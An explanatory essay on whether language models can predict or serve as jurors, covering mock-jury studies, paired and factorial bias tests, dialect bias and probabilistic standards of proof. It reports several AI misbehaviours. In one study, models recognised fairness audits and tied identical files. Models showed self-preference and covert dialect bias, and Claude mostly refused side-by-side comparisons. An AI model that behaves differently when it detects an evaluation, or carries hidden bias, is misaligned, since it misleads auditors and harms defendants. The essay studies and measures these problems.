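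The random forest was right about 82 per cent of the time. Three professional jury consultants saw the same questionnaires, and the majority vote of their predictions was right 69 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that always guessing the party favoured by most jurors in the test group would have been right about 57 per cent of the time. The random forest beat that baseline by about 25 percentage points, roughly twice the consultants' margin of 12.

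Adding race and gender to the attitude questions did not improve the program's accuracy. The most informative answers were about workplace fairness, discrimination and who is responsible when things go wrong. That makes sense because the case was a dispute over a sacking, but different questions might matter in a robbery trial. A language model might do better if its prompt described a juror's attitudes instead of their income bracket, although Murthy and colleagues did not test this.

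Their program needed 273 verdicts on the same case it was predicting, so a lawyer would have to run a large human mock jury before the program could help assess the people who turn up for voir dire. The program's task was somewhat easier than a real one, because the researchers left out anyone who sided with neither party.

### Human patterns in invented cases

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 deliberately debatable criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and checked by a practicing lawyer. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. GPT-5.4 also wrote a speech for each defendant and twelve juror profiles, evenly spread from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Twenty models then played every juror, with and without the defendant's speech, and produced more than 400,000 decisions.

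The benchmark scores each verdict for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crimes. The defendant's speech lowered the average severity by 0.55 points when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the jurors and raised it by 0.59 when Qwen3 did. It raised the average severity for 15 of the 20 models. A defense lawyer using these simulations to decide whether to let a client speak would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

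Depending on the model, 68 to 86 per cent of decisions had the same severity with and without the speech. The paper compares this with research in which most jurors stick to their first impression of a case. But each of the models' verdicts came from a separate prompt, so they had no first impression to stick to. An unchanged verdict shows only that the speech made no difference to the answer.

The jurors' politics had a clearer effect. Every model gave its harshest verdicts with strongly conservative juror profiles, and usually its most lenient with strongly liberal ones. To measure the effect of shared background, GPT-5.4 scored each defendant from −5 to +5 according to whether conservatives or liberals would be likelier to sympathize, and an expert corrected some of the scores. The paper multiplies this score by the juror's ideology score to calculate their fit, so a defendant at +3 has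 a fit of 12 with a juror at +4 and −12 with a juror at −4. With most models, the speech helped the defendant more when the fit was better, and fit was a more reliable influence than the speech's emotional force or remorse.

Studies of human jurors have found similar patterns, and the paper presents the resemblance as evidence that models can support mock-jury work. The resemblance is weak evidence that models can predict how a jury will decide. The claim that conservatives convict more readily is common enough that it was very probably in the models' training data, and a model can repeat it without being able to predict any particular jury's decision. The experiment also encouraged the result, since each simulated juror's prompt included the sentence "Your role background may affect your decision."

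A small human comparison in the paper's appendix gives a better idea of how well the models predict. Twelve laypeople judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the defendant's speech, which raised the severity of their verdicts by 0.29 points on average. On the same cases, the change in severity for the models ranged from a fall of 0.50 points to a rise of 0.92. Three models came within 0.03 points of the human figure, but identifying them required the human results. Nearly all the participants were close to the political center, so the comparison could not test the effects of ideology or shared background, the two clearest findings from the models. The experiment also did not include deliberation, in which jurors might have persuaded one another to change their first answers.

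### Commercial simulated juries

Companies already sell simulated juries, but independent evidence about them is discouraging. In 2025, Schweitzer and Salerno compared commercially available AI mock jurors with human decisions in two cases. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes their conclusion that the predictions differed widely from human decisions, and also "differ among each other and even within themselves". Variation between runs of the same simulation is a fault only if it is unlike the variation between real juries, which can also decide the same case differently. The firm's account gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

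According to the Holland & Hart post, such failures are inevitable. The argument is that a model can explain how to change an oil filter because the internet is full of instructions, but nothing online records how jurors will react to a new case. The same objection applies to consultants, who also have to reason from old cases to new ones, yet the post predicts that their experience will give better answers than AI. In the wrongful-termination experiment, a fairly simple program beat three consultants, but only after training on human verdicts in the same case. This supports the post's point that a forecast needs evidence about how people react to the case itself.

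*The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Yeykelis is the chief executive of Viewpoints.ai, which supplied the simulated jury. In March 2026, lawyers at a conference in Nashville presented an invented case to a panel of local residents. In the case, a woman hurt her ankle on a bar's mechanical bull, then broke her leg when a drunk customer from the same bar hit the pedal-powered vehicle she was riding in. The human jury voted 7 to 4 for the defense. Viewpoints.ai's software created 100 simulated jurors and combined them into 10,000 different juries, and the most common result was 7 to 5 for the defense.

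The agreement is weak evidence that the software can predict verdicts. Only 23 per cent of the simulated juries split 7 to 5 for the defense, their most common result, and twelve people tossing coins would split that way about 19 per cent of the time. If forced to make an award, the human jury would have given the plaintiff a little over $50,000, while the simulated figure was $200,000. Even a closer match in one case could be luck. A convincing test would record the software's forecasts for dozens of cases before the human juries met, then compare them with the juries' verdicts and awards.

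Reeves and Yeykelis make a better case for simulation as a source of ideas. Their simulated jurors were quick and cheap to question, so a lawyer could test many versions of an opening statement on them. If a simulated juror asks why nobody has produced the bar's surveillance video, the question is useful whether or not a real juror would have asked it. The human jurors in Nashville did want to see the video.

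### Whether newer models predict better

Newer models have superseded the three that Harrington and Stillwell compared with their participants, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models make the same errors, and their greater capability is not enough reason to assume that they don't. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human ratings, although it was the only one of the three not designed specially for reasoning. Because the study included only one model from each company, that difference in design could be unrelated to the result.

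The human comparison in JuryBench is consistent with this, though twelve people are too few to settle much. The defendant's speech raised the severity of the human verdicts by 0.29 points, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0.65 for the newer GPT-5.5, so the newer model was further from the human result.

A model can also predict human decisions poorly because it follows the law more closely than people do. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. That may be desirable in a judge, but a lawyer who used the model to predict those judges' decisions would have underestimated the effect of a sympathetic defendant.

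The best support for using models to simulate jurors comes from research on what people consider reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated three earlier experiments using models in place of people, and collected more than 10,000 simulated judgments. When deciding whether someone had been negligent, the models, like the human participants, gave more weight to what people normally do than to the costs and benefits of taking more care. They also resembled ordinary consumers more than lawyers in judging that a hidden fee could be unfair and still enforceable. But the models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. A lawyer could use such a model to choose which arguments to test on a human mock jury, but should not trust it to predict the size of an award.

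*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models from six companies with 500 people. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers, although they were still statistically distinguishable from them. Staying within that range is a fairly easy test, which Model A would have passed by answering 6 every time. The models also tended to favor governments and corporations, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. A lawyer who uses such models to rehearse a case against a police department or a large company could therefore become too pessimistic and settle for too little.

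## Screening an AI juror for bias

During voir dire, potential jurors make claims that lawyers can check. If a potential juror swears that she has never met the defendant, and a lawyer finds out that she worked with his brother, the lawyer can ask the judge to remove her. Some of the same questions make sense for an AI juror. The parties would want to know whether its training data covered the case and whether its developer has a stake in the result. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favored candidates and technologies linked to whichever model they identified as, so a court should probably not let a chatbot decide a lawsuit against the company that built it.

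Asking a model whether it is prejudiced is not very useful. Developers train chatbots to express fair-minded opinions, so a biased model and an unbiased one will usually give the same reassuring answer. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed a significant bias in only 1 of 12 cases when researchers asked it direct questions. When they had it play characters from different social groups, the characters' choices differed significantly by group in 11 of the 12. The direct answers revealed little about how the model would behave, although playing a character in a stereotyped way isn't the same as judging a defendant unfairly.

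Follow-up questions are not enough to screen an AI juror for bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes experiments by Bai and colleagues in which most models that passed direct tests of prejudice still made biased associations between words. When asked how it might be wrong, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations. This is better than a denial, but a model trained on thousands of articles about prejudice can write a plausible admission of bias after almost any answer, so the admission is poor evidence that prejudice affected a particular verdict.

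### Trying the same case more than once

A tester can have a model judge the same case again with no memory of the first time, which no court can do with a human juror. This allows a paired test, in which the tester writes a second version of the case and changes only one detail that should make no difference, such as the defendant's job. The model judges each version in a separate conversation. Because the same prompt can produce different verdicts, the tester repeats both versions many times, compares the conviction rates and calculates whether chance alone could easily explain the gap.

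A tester may need hundreds of verdicts on each version to detect a bias. If a model's true conviction rates on the two versions were 17.5 and 25 per cent, the tester would need about 460 verdicts on each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A factorial experiment tests several details at once by using every combination of them. Two races, two jobs, two numbers of accusers and three reporting delays make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions. To measure the effect of race, the tester compares verdicts in the twelve versions with a Black defendant and the twelve with a white one. Both groups contain the same combinations of the other details, so those details cannot explain a difference in verdicts between the groups. The tester can then regroup the same verdicts to measure the effect of the defendant's job, and check whether race matters more in some combinations than in others.

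### One sexual assault case in 24 versions

Pekka Santtila's team tested language models for juror bias in *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025). They repeated a 2023 study of human mock jurors by Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo, using the same eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial. The defendant was Black or white, worked as a landscaper or a dentist, and had one accuser or five. The report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, giving 2,304 responses in all.

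The models rated the probability of guilt at 63.56 out of 100 on average, compared with 58.82 for the human mock jurors. Yet they returned a guilty verdict only 21 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the humans, apparently because their threshold for conviction was higher. All four details affected the models' verdicts.

| Change to the case | Odds ratio for a guilty verdict | 95 per cent confidence interval |
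| --- | --- | --- |
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.58 | 1.29 to 1.93 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 | 1.02 to 1.53 |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 | 1.25 to 2.05 |
| Five accusers instead of one | 18.16 | 12.92 to 25.93 |

The article describes the first result as white defendants being 1.58 times more likely to be found guilty, but 1.58 is an odds ratio. It multiplies the odds of conviction, which are the chance of a guilty verdict divided by the chance of an acquittal. Suppose, for illustration, that the models convicted 17.5 per cent of Black defendants. The odds would be 0.175 / 0.825, or about 0.21. Multiplying by 1.58 gives about 0.34, which corresponds to a conviction rate of about 25 per cent, or 1.4 times the original rate. The difference between the two readings grows with the odds ratio. If the models convicted 3.4 per cent of defendants with one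 accuser, an odds ratio of 18.16 would raise the rate to about 39 per cent, which is about 11 times the original rate.

The human mock jurors were also harsher on the white defendant. Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation by asking the models nine questions before each verdict, including how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed. The models rated the white defendant as more typical, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the race effect. If the cause is a stereotype about sex offenders, the bias might disappear or reverse in a robbery trial. A court that screened only for prejudice against Black defendants, or only with one type of crime, could therefore approve a biased model.

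One of the nine questions asked how worried the model was about appearing racist, which could have influenced the verdict that followed. The question probably doesn't explain the bias against white defendants, because an earlier pilot with GPT-4o and Claude also found such a bias without asking any of the questions.

In the main experiment, Claude showed no significant race effect in its guilt ratings. This is weak evidence that it is unbiased, because its ratings varied little for any reason, with a standard deviation of only 2.70 points. The regression figures also imply that Claude almost never convicted, with odds of conviction about one hundredth of o1's, though this is hard to reconcile with the article's report of no significant difference between the models' verdicts. A juror who acquits everybody treats Black and white defendants identically, so an informative bias test needs cases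 in which the model convicts fairly often, but not always.

The experiment also covers only one invented case. Its 2,304 responses are enough to establish fairly precisely how three old models reacted to that transcript, but not how the same models would react to a different one.

### When a difference is not bias

A paired test shows that a detail changed the verdict, but someone still has to decide whether it should have. The defendant's race was irrelevant to this case, but the reporting delay could matter, because memories fade and a juror may reasonably give less weight to one that is 35 years old.

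The number of accusers is the hardest of the four. Sun and colleagues call it a logical fallacy to infer from repeated allegations that someone is more likely to have committed a particular crime. That seems too strong. If five people who have never met describe similar assaults by the same man, the chance that all of them are lying or mistaken is lower than the chance that one of them is. The inference is much weaker, though still not a fallacy, if they read about each other's accusations first.

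Most legal systems restrict evidence of a defendant's other offenses, because jurors may convict someone for being a bad person rather than for the crime charged. In US federal courts, Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using a person's other acts to show that they tend to behave that way. Rule 413 makes an exception for sexual assault cases, where the judge may admit evidence that the defendant committed other sexual assaults and the jury may consider it on any relevant matter. So the same odds ratio of 18.16 could reflect permitted reasoning in one court and a serious failure in another.

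The answers to the nine questions give some evidence of which kind of reasoning the models used. With five accusers, the models rated the defendant as more likely to commit sexual assault in many situations and the accuser as more credible. Both ratings partly accounted for the higher guilt scores. Relying on the defendant's propensity resembles the reasoning that Rule 404 forbids, while relying on the accuser's credibility is easier to defend. But each rating came from a single question, and a model's answer about its reasoning may not describe how it reached its verdict. A tester should establish what the law allows before running the test, and then write versions of the case in which the correct answer is clear.

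### Comparing two defendants side by side

Sun and colleagues also showed each model two transcripts together, identical except for one detail, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. The results are easy to misread because "p" here is a proportion, not the usual significance level. When the number of accusers varied, GPT-4o's p was 1.000, meaning it made the same choice every time. Sun and colleagues report this as no bias, as if the figure were a significance level, although they later list multiple accusers among the clearest effects. On race, GPT-4o's p was 0.083, which fits 1 comparison out of 12. They again report no bias, which is right if the model judged the defendants in the other 11 pairs equally likely to be guilty, but wrong if it chose the other defendant in all of them.

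The side-by-side results sometimes disagreed with the separate trials. In separate trials, the models convicted the dentist slightly more often than the landscaper, but side by side, o1 rated the landscaper as the more likely offender every time. This can happen because a side-by-side comparison draws attention to the one detail that differs. When the model has to choose and nothing else distinguishes the defendants, even a tiny preference can decide every pair. If the detail is race, the model may instead detect a fairness test and treat the two alike. Claude mostly refused to choose. Separate trials are the better guide to how an AI juror would behave, since a jury normally judges one defendant and never sees the same case with a different one.

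More recent work shows that a tie is hard to interpret. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. In one part of the study, the models ranked four files that were identical except for names suggesting different races, and tied them every time. They also tied every set of files that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked what the request was for, they described both kinds of comparison as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the models tied the files because the contents were the same or because they had recognized the test.

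Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by mixing stronger and weaker files, so that no single ranking looked like a test, and by using names from each group equally often at each level of quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time and stopped giving ties. Even so, none of the study's 36 planned comparisons between racial groups, across ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in some of the data to check their method. It reliably detected the larger ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute. Any test of an AI juror should include this step, because a finding of no bias means little if the test could not have detected bias.

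These results are encouraging because the study could rule out even a fairly small ranking penalty based on names in hiring. They don't cover criminal trials, though, and a name is a weak signal of race compared with hours of testimony. The effect of file order on the rankings was at least as large as any racial difference. Files listed first gained 0.11 places on average, so a tester who uses a case with two co-defendants should also swap their order.

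### Race in the way a witness speaks

Jurors can infer a person's race from speech even if nobody mentions it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. It adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. The models received pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy") and one in standard American English ("I am so happy"), as well as unpaired tweets. The study then measured the probability the models assigned to various words describing the writer.

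In one experiment, the models decided whether to convict the writer of a tweet, who was accused of an unspecified crime. They convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. In another, they chose between life imprisonment and death for a writer who had committed murder. They chose death 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain the differences.

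A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so a competent juror would have acquitted everyone. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, were doing something closer to word association than to fact-finding, and the gap of 6.6 percentage points is not an estimate of what would happen in a real trial. The more lasting finding is that the models' open and hidden biases differed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favorable adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked directly about African Americans, but only unfavorable ones, such as "lazy", when given the dialect without a racial label. Training on human feedback had improved the open associations but had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

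*Rejected Dialects* (2025) points to one possible reason. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The reward models in that study generally gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American Language. Training on such scores might do little to remove a chatbot's prejudice against the dialect, and could conceivably reinforce it.

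Later studies have found dialect bias in newer models too. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and asked about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, a more prestigious variety, did better than standard American English when the writer was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to race. However, another language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers only checked them.

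In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English was generally larger when the models were shown both dialect versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52 per cent. Race labels in the sexual assault case had the opposite effect, with the bias appearing in separate trials. Unlike two identical transcripts, two tweets in different dialects give the model differences in wording to judge. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, contrary to the earlier finding that open mentions of race produce favorable answers.

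None of these follow-up studies tested verdicts, so it is unclear how much dialect would affect a current model's judgment of a full trial. A racial label might make a model more lenient toward a Black defendant even as the dialect in his testimony makes it harsher. A tester who changed only the label would see only the leniency.

### Consistency and impartiality

In the sexual assault study, the standard deviation of the models' guilt ratings ranged from 2.70 points for Claude to 11.84 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for the human mock jurors, depending on the version of the case. This consistency would make the result of a trial depend less on who happened to be on the jury, but a consistent model could still be unfair to the same people every time.

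The model in the illustration, which convicts 25 per cent of white defendants and 17.5 per cent of Black defendants on the same evidence, would convict 75 more people per 1,000 white defendants than per 1,000 Black defendants. Human jurors have prejudices too, but these differ from person to person, so some cancel out within a jury or across many trials. Prejudices that most people share do not cancel out, and the human mock jurors in the 2023 study had the same bias against the white defendant as the models.

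Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, measured consistency and bias separately. They started from 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's gender or wealth, the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of fact. They asked 16 models for a prison sentence in each. They counted a model as inconsistent if its sentence changed when the fact changed, and as biased only if the changes tended to go in one direction. If making the defendant a woman lengthened half the sentences and shortened the other half by similar amounts, the model would be inconsistent about gender but not biased.

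Hu and colleagues found that changing a supposedly irrelevant fact altered the sentence in more than 15 per cent of documents on average, with the randomness of the models' answers set to its minimum. They tested 96 values of these facts for bias, so at their loosest threshold about ten would look significant by chance even if a model were perfectly fair. In 14 of 15 models, the number of significant values was too high for chance to be a likely explanation. The defendant's wealth was among the most frequent causes of bias. Where gender mattered, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants registered as living in the countryside tended to receive longer ones. Studies of human judges have found both patterns.

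Models with more random answers showed fewer significant biases, but random variation makes a systematic difference harder to detect, so this result doesn't show that randomness makes a juror fairer. Repeating each case more often would probably reveal some of the undetected biases, just as a slightly unfair coin is easier to identify after ten thousand tosses than after ten.

The study also found that models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges were more biased. An AI juror trained to predict past human decisions may therefore also learn the prejudices in them. Newer and larger models were no fairer, but most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning. Current models' results on hiring suggest that this finding may be out of date, at least for names. The task was sentencing, which American jurors rarely do, and the models' sentences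 differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

Consistency makes a model's errors easier to test for. If a model repeats an error, testers can find it, measure it and check whether a new version has fixed it, whereas nobody can rerun a trial to discover a human juror's prejudice. This advantage holds only if outsiders can test the exact model that the court uses and the developer does not change it afterwards.

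### Removing the bias or hiding the trait

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, but this may have little effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* repeated six experiments with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The models' preference for their own side stayed the same in five and fell slightly in the sixth. Racial bias might respond better, but a court should test that before relying on the instruction. A court would also be wise not to give an AI juror an invented life story, because simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* were generally more lenient towards defendants who shared their background.

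Further training has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to give a tweet in African American English the same scores it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the average gap between the two versions shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The improvement was less reliable when it rated both versions together. A prompt asking for unbiased ratings sometimes worked better than the training, but its effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

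Another approach is to hide the trait so that the model cannot react to it. California already requires this of its prosecutors, who must make an initial charging decision from a police report with race, names and skin color removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe bc2, their program that uses a language model to make these deletions. The program has to distinguish a black suspect from a black car, and the name Will from the verb. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. On a sample of real police reports, the latest version removed everything the law requires from 96.7 per cent of the narratives, with a single missed word counted as a failure.

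Even with racial terms removed, a street address can suggest a person's race almost as clearly as a label, and California's law does not require prosecutors' offices to hide addresses. The program also deletes locations and details such as hairstyles, which removes 43.1 per cent of the information about race left after the legally required deletions. This figure measures how well the program hides race and does not show whether prosecutors' decisions became fairer.

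Hiding a trait is harder at trial, because the trait may be part of the evidence. If a witness says that the robber was white, the jury needs to know whether the defendant is. A defendant's job is irrelevant to most assaults but can be essential in a bribery case, where the prosecution may have to prove that he held public office. Hu and colleagues left some crimes out of their tests for this reason. Dialect is even harder to hide, because a program that rewrote testimony in standard English might change its meaning. Abdullah and Orji cite research in which official court transcribers made enough errors in recording African American English to distort the record, and an automatic rewrite could make similar mistakes.

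When a trait has to stay in the transcript, a court could run a paired test. It would give the AI juror the real transcript many times, along with versions that changed the defendant's race or job, and compare the verdicts before accepting any of them. If a witness described the robber as white, the test would have to change that description along with the defendant's race, so that the evidence stayed equally strong. A clear difference in verdicts would be grounds for removing the model from the case, as a judge removes a human juror for cause. The test would find only the biases that somebody thought to look for, so both sides would need a say in which details to change.

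## Weighing evidence and applying the standard of proof

A model could treat Black and white defendants alike and still convict both on weak evidence. An AI juror therefore also has to judge how strongly the evidence supports each side and whether that support meets the standard of proof. Legal theorists disagree about what this involves. Under legal probabilism, the fact-finder estimates the probability of guilt and convicts if it is high enough, so an AI juror would need to estimate probabilities accurately. Under relative plausibility, the fact-finder asks which side's story explains the evidence better, which requires an AI that is good at coming up with explanations and comparing them.

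### How probable guilt has to be

Legal probabilists usually derive the threshold for conviction from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of guilt, C the cost of convicting an innocent person and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one. A conviction is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. The expected cost of an acquittal is pA. Convicting is the less costly choice when

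(1 − p)C < pA

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + A), and therefore

p > C / (C + A)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 0.909. The ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In most civil cases, wrongly finding for the plaintiff is about as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, so the threshold is 0.5, which matches the "more likely than not" standard.

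Before the formula can give a threshold for conviction, someone must make a moral judgment about how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) ties the harm of a wrongful conviction to the severity of the punishment. On an illustrative scale where every three years in prison adds one unit of harm, the probability of guilt required to convict is about 0.91 for a murder with a 30-year sentence and about 0.57 for shoplifting, which Dutch law punishes with up to four years and a fine. Günther offers these numbers only as a proof of concept, but a court that used them could convict someone of shoplifting despite a chance of about 43 per cent that the person was innocent. American courts use the same wording, "beyond a reasonable doubt", for both theft and murder.

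An AI juror's verdicts would reflect some judgment of how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, even if nobody chose that ratio. A tester could estimate the ratio by comparing the model's guilt ratings with its verdicts. A model that starts to convict at a rating of 0.8 acts as if a wrongful conviction were only four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, because 0.8/0.2 is 4.

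Courts avoid expressing reasonable doubt as a numerical probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) cites a federal appeals court's view that jurors already understand reasonable doubt and that definitions only "muddy the water". It also describes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's worry that formulas would lead jurors to see their work as mechanical and forget its human side. An official threshold would also be awkward because a court that announced 0.909 would be telling a defendant convicted at exactly that level that it accepted a one in eleven chance that he was innocent.

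Some philosophers deny that a high probability of guilt is enough to convict. In a well-known hypothetical, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think a court should not convict any of them. An AI juror that only applied a probability threshold would convict all hundred in separate trials, although one is innocent. A few probabilists reply that the intuition is wrong, since courts convict on eyewitness testimony that is often less reliable. The question matters in practice because some American appeals courts have upheld convictions based almost entirely on a match in a DNA database. A court would have to decide what the right verdict is in such cases before it could test an AI on them.

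### Combining several pieces of evidence

Probabilists measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule for updating:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a man is on trial for burglary, and the fact-finder starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. A shoe print has a likelihood ratio of 10, one neighbor's identification a ratio of 5 and a second neighbor's a ratio of 4. The fact-finder may multiply the three ratios only if the items of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the man is guilty, learning about one item doesn't change the probability of the others. If the second neighbor talked to the first before going to the police, the two identifications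 share a source, and their combined ratio might be only 6 instead of 20.

| | Independent neighbors | Neighbors who had talked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds before the evidence | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Odds after the evidence | 200 to 9 | 60 to 9 |
| Probability of guilt | 0.957 | 0.870 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.909 | Guilty | Not guilty |

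The verdict changes even though both neighbors say the same things in court. Real courts have made this mistake. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a pediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, then multiplied that figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or conditions at home could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

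A paired test can check whether an AI considers how independent the witnesses are. The tester writes two versions of a case, one where the witnesses never met and one where they discussed their accounts with each other. The conviction rate should be lower in the second. The evidence has to be close to the threshold for conviction, because losing one independent witness should make little difference to an overwhelming case.

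The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. From even odds, the man is 98 per cent likely to be guilty even if the neighbors had talked, but from odds of 1 to 99, he is only 67 per cent likely to be guilty even if they had not. Günther proposes setting the starting probability at one minus the threshold, to express the presumption of innocence as a number. With a threshold of 0.909, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of more than 100. This removes the arbitrariness only by stipulation, because it ignores how many of the people who reach trial are guilty. A language model's starting odds come from its training and can't be observed directly. A tester could roughly estimate them by giving the model a charge with no evidence and asking for a guilt rating as well as a verdict.

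### Comparing the two sides' stories

According to the story model of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors build stories from the evidence and choose the one that is most coherent and complete and fits the evidence best. Few jurors multiply likelihood ratios. In *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (2018), the legal scholars Pardo and Allen defend a similar theory of proof. One difficulty they raise for probabilists concerns claims with several elements, each of which the plaintiff must prove. If two independent elements are each 70 per cent likely, the plaintiff has proved both, but the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent. Comparing whole stories avoids the problem. Because of this problem, a model might find for the plaintiff when asked about each element but for the defendant when asked about the whole claim, so a tester should ask both ways.

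Relative plausibility is harder to apply in criminal cases. In a civil case the better story wins, but a criminal jury must acquit if the prosecution's story is better but still leaves a reasonable doubt. *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* objects that it is unclear what the comparison means under the criminal standard.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two accounts are compatible because one describes the fact-finder's task and the other describes a way of doing it. If judgments of plausibility meet some basic consistency requirements, comparing the plausibility of two stories amounts to comparing their probabilities. A tester can use these requirements whichever account is right. Irrelevant evidence should have no effect, no evidence should count twice, and the order in which the fact-finder considers the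 evidence should not matter.

Lazic's comparison leaves out innocent explanations that neither side offers. Suppose the prosecution's story is 40 per cent likely, the defense's story is 4 per cent likely, and these other explanations make up the remaining 56 per cent. The prosecution's story is ten times as likely as the defense's, yet the defendant is probably innocent. Lazic would require the defense to offer a real alternative instead of just saying "not guilty", but a criminal defendant has no duty to explain anything. An AI juror would need to look for other innocent explanations itself, because choosing only between the lawyers' stories would shift the burden of proof onto the defendant.

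A benchmark could also check the steps between the evidence and the conclusion. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 453 Chinese cases to test whether models can lay out these steps, including the everyday generalizations that connect them. In its example from an English murder case, the inference that Edith Thompson incited her younger lover to kill her husband rests partly on the belief that older women tend to dominate. That premise looks much weaker once it is written down. But language models drafted the benchmark's answer key before people corrected it, so a model could score well partly by reasoning like the models that wrote the draft.

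### One gun and a firearms expert

The largest experiment on how a model weighs a single kind of evidence is *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4o a case that human mock jurors had judged in a 2020 study by Garrett and colleagues. In the case, a masked man fires into the floor of a convenience store during a failed robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a 9-mm handgun, and an examiner compares it with the bullet from the store. The case contains almost no other evidence.

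The researchers tested seven conclusions by the examiner, from "inconclusive" to a firm identification. They ran each with and without a cross-examination, in which the examiner admitted to a defense lawyer that no formal rules define a match and claimed never to have made an error. They also ran each of these combinations with and without giving the model material from a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report found only one properly designed study of examiners' accuracy, with a false-positive rate that could be as high as 1 in 46. The researchers ran each of the 28 versions 200 times, which gave 5,600 sets of answers.

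GPT-4o convicted in 9.4 per cent of runs, while 50.4 per cent of the human mock jurors convicted. Cross-examination and the report each reduced convictions almost to zero.

| | Convictions in 2,800 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Without cross-examination | 521 |
| With cross-examination | 4 |
| Without the scientific report | 524 |
| With the scientific report | 1 |

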